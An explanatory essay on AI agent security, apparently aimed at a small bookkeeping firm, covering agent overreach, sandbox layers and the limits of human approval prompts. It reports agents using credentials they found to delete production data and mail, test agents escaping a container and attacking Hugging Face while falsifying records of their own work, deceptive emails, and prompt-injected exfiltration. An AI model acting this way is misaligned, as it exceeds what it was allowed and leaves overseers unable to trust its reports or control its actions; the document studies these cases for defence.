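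Research on agent security often has the same gap. Wang and colleagues sort the threats to OpenClaw into three layers. Most of the threats they name involve an attacker, although they acknowledge that a model's faulty reasoning can also cause unintended operations.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

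- Overeager behaviour: the agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find.
- An honest mistake: the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.
- Prompt injection: text that an attacker planted redirects the agent to the attacker's task.
- A misaligned model: the model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice.

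Only prompt injection needs an attacker. Anthropic tuned its automated reviewer for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes because its staff had seen examples of both in internal use. They keep a log of such incidents. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and in another, an agent attempted changes to a live database. The table gives five more examples that Anthropic adapted from the log.

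| Situation | What the agent did | Why auto mode would block it |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a program's code) | Listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those matching a pattern | The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local copies |
| An authentication error interrupted a task | Searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens | Those tokens might be for a different task |
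| A user asked it to cancel "my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job might belong to somebody else |
| The agent needed to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post it on an outside website | The user might consider the script confidential |
| A check failed before a software release | Ran the release again with an option that skips the check | The release could affect systems that other people use |

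The search for other tokens is especially relevant to an agent that holds credentials. Suppose the bookkeeping agent's token for the accounting system expires while it is processing invoices. The agent could search the computer, find the bookkeeper's password in a notes file and use it to finish the work. The accounting system would accept the password, and the bookkeeper would see only a completed task. Restricting the agent's own token gives little protection if a broader credential is stored where the agent can read it.

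### Which actions count as overreach

Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user authorised, taken by an agent that no attacker has manipulated. Having technical permission for an action does not mean the user authorised it, since an agent that causes damage by overreaching always had enough access to do so.

Authorisation is harder to define. Anthropic's reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it. Taken literally, that rule would cover nearly everything an agent does, because the model chooses each step. In practice, auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the current project without review, partly because people can inspect and reverse those edits. A similar rule would let the bookkeeping agent decide which dates to search in the mailbox but not whether to merge two suppliers' records.

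An agent can cause damage without overreaching. If it misreads a smudged total and enters a bill for $6,400 instead of $640, it has done its assigned task badly. If it pays the $640 twice after mistaking a timeout for a failure, the second payment is overreach, because the bookkeeper authorised only one. Better judgement about the user's wishes might prevent the second payment, but only a check against the invoice would catch the wrong total.

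### Two deletions

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. By her account, which Willison quotes, this had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to fit the model's limit. The shorter version omitted her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting mail. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm she sent three messages telling it to stop. It continued until she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

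The extent of the loss is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports, in a summary marked as AI-generated, that hundreds of emails were deleted. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete them.

Yue's safeguards were all text in the conversation. A rule in the harness that required confirmation for every deletion would have survived the compaction. Her stop requests had the same weakness, since a chat message stops an agent only if the harness interrupts the run or the model acts on the message. An owner needs another way to stop an agent, such as ending its process or revoking its access at the mail service, and should test it before an emergency.

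The other case involved a credential that the agent was never meant to use. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at the hosting company Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups PocketOS relied on, so the company went back to a three-month-old copy.

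According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens would have solved only part of the problem. As Abdelwahab describes them, they are restricted to particular projects or environments, whereas Crane needed a token that could only change domains.

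Railway later recovered the data. Its dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. The company has since added the delay there too. Owners should check that a safeguard covers the interfaces agents use as well as the screens people use.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because the model produced it afterwards in answer to a question, and a plausible explanation may not describe what led to the earlier call. If the agent did make that guess, the case combines two of Anthropic's reasons: the agent was overeager in using a token it had found and mistaken about what the deletion would destroy.

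### The test incidents of 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents had attacked real organisations while being tested on their hacking ability. Anthropic's earliest incident was in April. All three had given the agents cybersecurity challenges with some of the usual safeguards switched off, so that the results would reflect what the models could do.

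OpenAI's agents caused the most serious incident. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how they escaped an environment without direct internet access and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

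Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many had received tasks that errors in the test had made impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

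OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. There were so many records that the outside researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their account of motives is less certain than the list of damage.

None of Anthropic's four reasons quite fits these agents. They were pursuing a passing score, which is close to their assigned task. But they were not simply mistaken about the task's limits, and many studied how to falsify the records of their own work. OpenAI calls their behaviour misaligned.

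Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Four runs reached one company's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model published a malicious software package. Within about an hour, the package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. The model then used credentials taken from that company to go further into its systems. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

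Anthropic attributes these incidents mainly to the test setup and found no sign that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. A false belief explains much of what happened, but not all of it, because in the four runs against the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped after reaching the same conclusion. This is weak evidence that newer models behave better, since the incidents involved three models in three different situations.

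The AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents it tested internet access, Scientific American reports, so they had no need to escape. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The agents created false identities on GitHub, sent deceptive emails and tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept their code, which the maintainer rejected. The 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI knows of no resulting harm. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

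### From tests to ordinary use

None of these figures gives the chance that a bookkeeping agent will attack somebody. AISI's rate was about one run in twelve and Anthropic's about one in 23,500, but AISI ran a narrow set of challenges with internet access enabled, while Anthropic searched a large, mixed collection of runs. In both cases the task was to break into something. An agent that enters invoices has no such instruction, and it usually works with more safeguards and for less time.

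The safeguards appear to matter a great deal. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and harness of its coding product Codex reduced the tendency to compromise systems outside the task to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that its automated reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. These are the developers' own findings, made after the event, and they may not apply to a firm that uses OpenClaw, which has a different harness and instructions.

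The habit of looking for another route when the intended one fails carries over to ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models increasingly probed their surroundings during training, especially when tools or internet access were missing, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work when a credential failed, and it searched for another one. Expired passwords, missing attachments and invoices that match no order are common obstacles in offices. The bookkeeping firm can make workarounds less likely by giving the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as a list where it records invoices it could not enter. That will not prevent every workaround, so the firm still has to limit what a workaround could reach.

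### Fallible employee or untrusted insider

An owner can model the agent as a fallible employee, who means well but misunderstands instructions, or as an untrusted insider, who may use any access they have against the firm. The choice affects which controls seem worthwhile.

Ordinary incidents mostly support the employee model. Neither Yue's agent nor the one at PocketOS appears to have been working against its user. Even in the attack on Hugging Face, an employee who helped write that company's account concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). The measures that follow from this model are those a good manager would use: clear instructions, limited duties, a trial period, drafts that someone can correct, and ways to undo mistakes. They take little effort and prevent many errors.

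But an agent's mistakes are harder to manage than an employee's. Abdelwahab observes that a person knows why they are running a command and tends to stop and ask for help after an error, whereas an agent often continues and may make matters worse. A new employee told to wait for permission will normally remember the instruction an hour later, but Yue's agent did not. An employee would also need much longer than three minutes to go through a large inbox by hand.

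The insider model applies even if the agent has no bad intentions. A prompt injection or a malicious skill can make a well-behaved agent serve an attacker, and the owner cannot know beforehand when that will happen. In the Hugging Face attack, agents worked around controls while acknowledging that they were out of bounds, which is a reason to use the insider model even without an attacker. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The insider model therefore implies limits the agent cannot change, records it cannot edit, and a second party for large payments. It also implies checking the bank statement instead of relying on the agent's report that it has paid a bill.

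Applied without limit, the insider model would rule out using the agent at all, since nobody would knowingly give a thief access to their bank account. It can also lead an owner to prepare for theft and overlook mistakes. A list of approved payees, for instance, does not prevent duplicate payments.

The insider model is the better basis for deciding what the agent can reach, because those limits have to hold whatever causes a dangerous action. The employee model is more useful for the work the agent does within those limits, where most errors will be ordinary. An owner can test a control by asking whether it would still work if the agent tried to get round it. A daily cap enforced by the bank passes this test, while an instruction to confirm before deleting fails it. Instructions are still worth giving, but the firm should not count on them when it calculates its largest possible loss.

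The model's own behaviour still matters when limits are strict. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Isolation, layer by layer

Isolation limits what an agent can reach, whatever the reason for its actions. The bookkeeping firm could build it up in five layers.

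**File access.** The operating system checks every attempt to open a file, and a sandbox adds its own rules to those checks. The rules might let the agent read and write in one folder of invoices, read the PDF library and open nothing else. The agent then cannot open the bookkeeper's saved passwords or the firm's contracts, even though they are on the same disk. The rules should also prevent the agent from changing its own configuration and skills, because it could otherwise weaken the sandbox for the next session.

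**Processes.** File rules help only if they also apply to every program the agent starts. Otherwise the agent could write a script and use it to open the forbidden file. A sandbox applies its restrictions to new processes and stops them from reading or controlling programs outside. The firm needs to know which components run inside the sandbox, since a harness may confine shell commands but leave plugins or the browser unconfined. Containers share the host's kernel, the central part of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which usually makes escape harder. OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to get out of a container, and the company now runs risky code in virtual machines with separate network controls.

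The sandbox's **network allowlist** blocks outgoing connections to any address not on it. For this agent, the list might contain the mail server, the accounting service, the bank and the company that runs the model. A malicious script could still collect data inside the sandbox, but it could not send the data to an unlisted server.

An allowlist also gives an agent access to whatever the listed services can do, as with Claude Cowork and Anthropic's file-upload service. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct internet access but allowed them to use an internal store of software packages. That store could reach the internet, and the agents exploited flaws in it to reach the internet themselves. OpenAI now enforces network limits at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, and prevents programs inside the sandbox from changing them. A small office can apply part of this by keeping shared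 drives and general file-transfer services off the allowlist and setting the rules on a router or firewall that the agent has no password for.

**A separate account or machine.** An agent running under its own user account can't use the bookkeeper's access to files and saved logins unless someone has shared them with that account. A separate computer adds protection if the agent gains full control of the machine it runs on, and is easy to switch off. Neither protects the online services the owner connects the agent to. Yue's agent had a Mac mini to run on, but it deleted mail from an account she had connected to it. A separate computer also gives little protection if the bookkeeper signs in to the firm's shared drive on it.

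**Backups the agent cannot reach.** A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete or overwrite the backup. PocketOS's usual backups were in the same volume as the live data and were lost with it. Railway recovered the database from copies it also kept elsewhere for disaster recovery. The bookkeeping firm could have a separate service copy the books every night, using a login the agent never holds, to storage the agent cannot access.

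A backup can restore only the data that existed when it was made. With a nightly copy and 400 invoices a month, the firm might have to re-enter about 19 invoices, or one working day's worth. The firm must also keep backups for longer than an error might go unnoticed. If the agent corrupts a supplier record and nobody notices for 40 days, every copy in a 30-day backup history will contain the corrupted version. Restoring data also takes time. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage at PocketOS, and Crane spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails.

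Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability must be configured separately and anything that needs network access weakens the isolation.

### Services the agent has to use

The layers protect against different events, and some events pass through all of them.

| Event | File and process limits | Network allowlist | Separate account or machine | Protected backup |
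|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skill's script sends the bookkeeper's saved passwords to a stranger | Prevents the script from reading them | Blocks the stranger's server | Keeps the passwords out of reach | No help |
| The agent deletes a folder of contracts from the office computer | Prevents it if the folder is off limits | No help | Prevents it unless the folder is shared | Restores the folder |
| The agent deletes the firm's online mail | No help | No help, because the mail server is on the list | No help | Restores mail up to the last copy |
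| The agent pays a supplier twice | No help | No help, because the bank is on the list | No help | No help |

The duplicate payment gets through because it looks like any other payment. The agent runs in its sandbox, connects to the bank's listed address and presents a valid credential. The network filter can normally detect only an encrypted connection to a permitted site. Even if the filter could read the request, the account number would be correct and the amount plausible. Whether the payment is wrong depends on facts outside the request, such as what the bookkeeper wanted and whether the firm has already paid.

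Tightening the sandbox cannot solve this without cutting off a service the agent needs. The firm has to set the limits at the services, with narrowly scoped credentials, a cap at the bank, a delay before deletions become final, and a rule in the accounting system that rejects a second payment for the same invoice number. A legitimate but unusual payment will sometimes break such a rule, and then someone has to decide whether to allow it.

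## Why human approval cannot review every operation

Many agent products use approval prompts throughout the day, each asking a person to allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found them in 15 of 21 products in April 2026. The prompts are attractive because, if a bookkeeper must allow every action, neither a forged invoice nor the agent's own mistake can do harm without the bookkeeper's consent.

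The argument against relying on that consent has five premises:

1. An agent performs more operations than a person has time to examine.
2. A prompt usually shows a command, and the person has to guess its effect.
3. People pay less attention as prompts repeat.
4. A sequence of steps can do harm even if each step looks acceptable.
5. What runs can differ from what the person approved.

Each problem has partial remedies. Together, the problems support the limited conclusion that an agent's owner can't rely on approving every action as the main control against serious harm.

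### Too many operations

The bookkeeping agent enters about 19 invoices on a working day. Suppose each takes 16 tool calls, including searching the mailbox, opening the attachment, running the PDF script, looking up the supplier and creating the bill. That makes about 300 calls a day, and at 30 seconds each the bookkeeper would spend 2.5 hours approving them. If entering an invoice by hand takes five minutes, all 19 would take just over an hour and a half, which is less time than approving the agent's calls.

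*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) says that a coding agent may run hundreds of file operations and shell commands on a user's machine. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from its prompts.

Thirty seconds is a realistic time for a considered decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers who reviewed an agent's requests, half of which were harmful, using one of four kinds of prompt. The table's time for 300 decisions is the median multiplied by 300.

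| What the prompt showed | Median time per decision | Time for 300 decisions | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 1 hour 22 minutes | 55.0% |
| The action's exact details | 23.4 seconds | 1 hour 57 minutes | 43.3% |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events | 38.6 seconds | 3 hours 13 minutes | 32.5% |
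| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 33.2 seconds | 2 hours 46 minutes | 24.2% |

The volunteers who decided fastest also made the worst decisions, mostly because they had the least information. A firm that wants better decisions has to give its reviewer more to read.

Dangerous actions are also rare, so finding each one takes a lot of review time. At 300 calls a day, the agent makes about 6,300 calls a month. If one of them is dangerous, even a perfect reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each call needs 52.5 hours to catch it.

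### A command does not show its effect

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a way to cause it, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers often assigned a report more than one cause. They identified the model as a cause in 168 reports, the harness in 218, and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105.

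In 80 of those 105 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts gave the user too little information (six reports involved both). One prompt was a request to run `python3 setup.py`, an ordinary way to install Python software. Approving it allows any code in that file to run. The bookkeeper would have the same problem with a request to run the invoice script on today's PDF, because she couldn't tell from the request whether the script also opens the firm's contracts. A programmer would have to read the script and the library it uses, which takes far longer than 30 seconds.

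A command can be hard to read even when its purpose is simple. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it proposed a script of several commands with error handling and checks. The longest command it generated in their tests was 330 characters long.

People tend to report striking failures, and coding agents dominate the 290 reports, so 105 in 290 is not a reliable estimate of how often human review fails. The reports are more useful for showing how it fails. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on in 68% of cases as though nothing had gone wrong, which is a reason not to rely on the agent's own account of a command.

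YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, makes prompts clearer by asking about files instead of commands. When a program tries to open a protected file, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user about that file, whatever command led to the attempt. A bookkeeper who can't read a script can still say whether an invoice program should open the saved passwords.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 interventions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed about the same share of tasks (99% and 98%). Codex also averaged 0.4, because it asks for approval mainly when a command has to leave its sandbox. These results show that a harness can reduce the number of prompts, but the test did not measure whether people answer them better, because a program answered every prompt by choosing to allow.

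### Attention falls with repetition

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many approval prompts. In the largest experiment on it, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

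The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the number of commands that both, only one, or neither stopped can be calculated.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

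The reviewer missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of fatigue.

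The experiment has other limits. Anthropic paid for it, sells the product that did better, and published the result when it announced that product as the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may well have looked less carefully than a bookkeeper who knows that the firm's $180,000 is at risk. This would affect the comparison as well as the 13.6%, since artificial stakes don't make an automated reviewer less careful. The dangerous commands were also obvious ones, which are presumably the easiest for software to recognise.

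Anthropic examined user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users had real work at stake, but they were not randomly assigned to a mode and may use the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

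Anthropic's best-known figure, that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, is weak evidence that they review carelessly. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. The experiment is better evidence because it included a command that everyone should have refused.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle these prompts. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

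- 47.7% said that they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said that they skim them.
- 20.6% said that they approve by default.
- 33.6% said that they had become less careful over time.

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to work faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

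The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. They also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If a harness learns from a tired user's clicks which actions to allow automatically, it will give standing permission to actions the user approved only out of fatigue.

Encouragingly, 76.6% of the survey's respondents also said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If this is true, people save their attention for prompts that look dangerous, and an owner can help by making dangerous requests stand out.

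Experts might do better than ordinary users because they can read commands more quickly and recognise more of the dangerous ones. But they can't tell what a script contains without opening it, and they will also get tired if they review 300 commands a day. More than 40% of the survey's respondents had worked in IT for at least 11 years, but the published results don't report their answers separately. Anthropic describes its testers as professionals, but not as security specialists. None of these studies tested specialists guarding systems they were responsible for, so experts may do much better than the 13.6% suggests, but the bookkeeping firm doesn't employ one.

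### Fewer prompts and rules set in advance

As another remedy, harnesses can ask for approval less often. Wang and colleagues describe a research system, RTBAS, that asks only about risky actions. In controlled tests, it stopped every targeted attack while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%.

Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure in Anthropic's experiment. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Unless the prompts or the stakes also change, showing fewer prompts might only bring the miss rate back to that early level.

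In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested two ways of asking users for approval less often. The participants, 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 went beyond it, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

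One group of participants decided on every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and left ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the request. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| Group | Participants | Average prompts | Average time spent deciding | Overreach blocked |
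|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated reviewer first | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting the rules | 39.6% |

Removing eight of the 18 prompts did not visibly help the second group, even though the remaining prompts included every action it needed to refuse. The comparison is weak evidence about long-term fatigue, since 18 decisions at about eight seconds each are unlikely to exhaust anyone. Cutting 300 prompts to 20 might have a larger effect.

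The third group did worst, and the gap between it and the first group remained significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions, and they usually said yes when asked later. They personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the request and were carried out in this group. Every private-information action in the simulation went beyond the request, so "never" would have blocked all of them without affecting the task. But 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, which is understandable because they could not know in advance what actions would come up.

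Approving such an action can be reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, participants still approved 32% of overreach prompts in the first group and 61% in the third. The third group saw only the actions that its own rules sent back, and Yan's data cannot show why it approved a larger share of them. The session took about 11 minutes and put no real money or data at risk.

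An owner who sets a permission to "ask" postpones the decision. If the bookkeeper would always refuse to let the agent read the payroll file, blocking access works better than a prompt that somebody might approve in a hurry.

### Steps that look acceptable one at a time

Hossain and colleagues give an example that could come from the bookkeeping firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and allows the agent to send files, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's instruction.

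The same thing can happen without an attacker, for example if the agent picks the wrong table when building the report. Even an alert reviewer can't detect the problem by examining each action separately, because the harm depends on how one action relates to earlier ones.

One remedy is to show the approver what happened earlier in the task. Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of approval prompt, each on 20 volunteers who made 12 decisions apiece (960 in all), in tasks of up to 12 steps. Showing a log of earlier events and the user's original instructions reduced the approval of harmful requests from 55.0% to 32.5%. The researchers' own design combines the same facts into a statement of the consequence, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and volunteers who saw it approved 24.2% of the harmful requests.

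Supplying the facts fairly clearly helped, but the benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, the last two designs differed by 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. People also approved fewer legitimate requests when the prompts were richer, from 91.7% with the plainest prompt to 85.8% with the fullest. When the harm depended on several intermediate steps, the log and the consequence statement did equally badly, and people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

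Half the requests in this experiment were harmful. In an office almost none are, so a reviewer there expects fewer harmful requests and will probably miss a larger share of them.

A consequence statement needs monitoring software that records what each tool did and which files came from which. When Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately, it recognised 107 of 120 harmful requests and wrongly flagged five of 120 harmless ones. They also let it block actions without consulting anyone. Runs in which a harmful action took place fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

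The two tests used different cases, so their rates are not directly comparable. But software that can write a good prompt already has enough information to stop many harmful actions by itself. That information depends on the software's records. When the researchers removed some of them, the monitor recognised 51 of the 80 requests whose harm depended on earlier steps, down from 69. A reviewer who relies on the monitor's statement will miss the same harms.

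### What runs may not be what the person approved

Approval of a single action, like approval of a skill at installation, can outlast the facts it was based on. If the bookkeeper approves a script by name and the agent later edits the file, the approved name then refers to a script that does something different. The approval may also have been too broad from the start. In the one-word replacement that Zhong and colleagues describe, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. Accepting would also have covered later edits to other files.

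Michael and Roesner found related problems when they tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chat application once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". In Claude Cowork, an old session kept the folder permissions the user had given it, and the researchers found no way within the app to withdraw them permanently. These products may have changed since, but the tests show that a setting can appear to give users control they do not have.

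Refusals can be unclear too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and continued in some other way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another route, but refusing one command that opens a password file doesn't tell the agent whether it may get the password elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting an action and rejecting the whole approach.

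This premise is the easiest of the five to address with ordinary engineering. The harness can tie an approval to the exact action and ask again if anything changes. Hossain and colleagues' design does this by showing the tool, file and recipient that its monitor recorded, instead of the agent's description. It checks again if any of these change after the review. For a payment, the account number and amount fit on one line, so the reviewer can see everything they are approving. A script is harder, because a hash of the file doesn't cover what the script downloads when it runs.

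### Plans and finished work

People may review plans better than individual operations. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about, and the user sees it before turning to something else.

The 39% is good evidence that users engage with plans, but much weaker evidence that they notice dangers. A developer may reject a plan because it is clumsy or based on a misunderstanding of the task. In its experiment, Anthropic inserted a dangerous command into a permission prompt, but it reported no equivalent test with a dangerous step in a plan. A plan can also leave out the detail that matters. For example, "Update the supplier's record and enter the bill" is a reasonable plan for the paper supplier's invoice no matter who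 owns the new account number.

Approving a plan limits an agent only if the system enforces the plan. An ordinary agent can depart from it because of something it reads in an email. With CaMeL, a person could approve the planning model's program, and the harness would run only that program. Even then, the person would approve the steps without seeing the data they will process.

Review can also happen after the agent has done the work but before the work takes effect. YoloFS holds all of an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts or discards them. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did damage, such as a code-formatting tool that deleted documentation. Claude Code saw a list of the changes after each command. In eight tasks it noticed the damage and reversed it without help. In the other three it mistook the damage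 for part of the job, as when a setup program replaced the user's settings with standard ones. A user could still have rejected those changes, but the researchers had no people review them, so the test does not show how many people would have caught.

To review finished work, the bookkeeper might read one list at the end of the day showing 19 bills, their suppliers and amounts, and a mark beside any bank details that changed. The list is much easier to check than 300 commands, and seeing the bills side by side makes a duplicate more obvious. But the review comes too late for anything that has already left the firm, such as a payment or an email, unless the bank or the mail system can hold it. If the first step was wrong, the work that followed may also be wasted. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming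 everything at the end.

### Knowledge and responsibility

In their paper on human participation, Wang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that people are indispensable to agent security. They point out that a model reviewing another model can itself be attacked, and that no product they examined trusted a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. The second point is out of date, because auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans since 14 August.

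Their best argument is that some decisions depend on facts that only the user has. If the paper supplier's owner told the bookkeeper in person last week that the company was changing banks, the bookkeeper knows that the new account number is probably genuine. A better model can't infer this if nobody wrote it down.

This is a good reason to ask the bookkeeper about the account number, but not about the day's other 299 operations. Wang and colleagues largely agree. They call current approval prompts broken and want them reserved for higher risks. They also count writing rules and setting boundaries as human participation. A person can do both once, with time to think.

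Approval also records who took responsibility. A firm may need to know who released a payment, and a person whose name goes on the record has a reason to be careful. But a log of 300 approvals shows only that the bookkeeper pressed a button 300 times. If one of those approvals turns out to be a disaster, the firm can blame the bookkeeper for missing something that most of Anthropic's testers would also have missed, and may then fail to look for a control that would have worked. Feeling in control doesn't show that review is effective either, since Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least.

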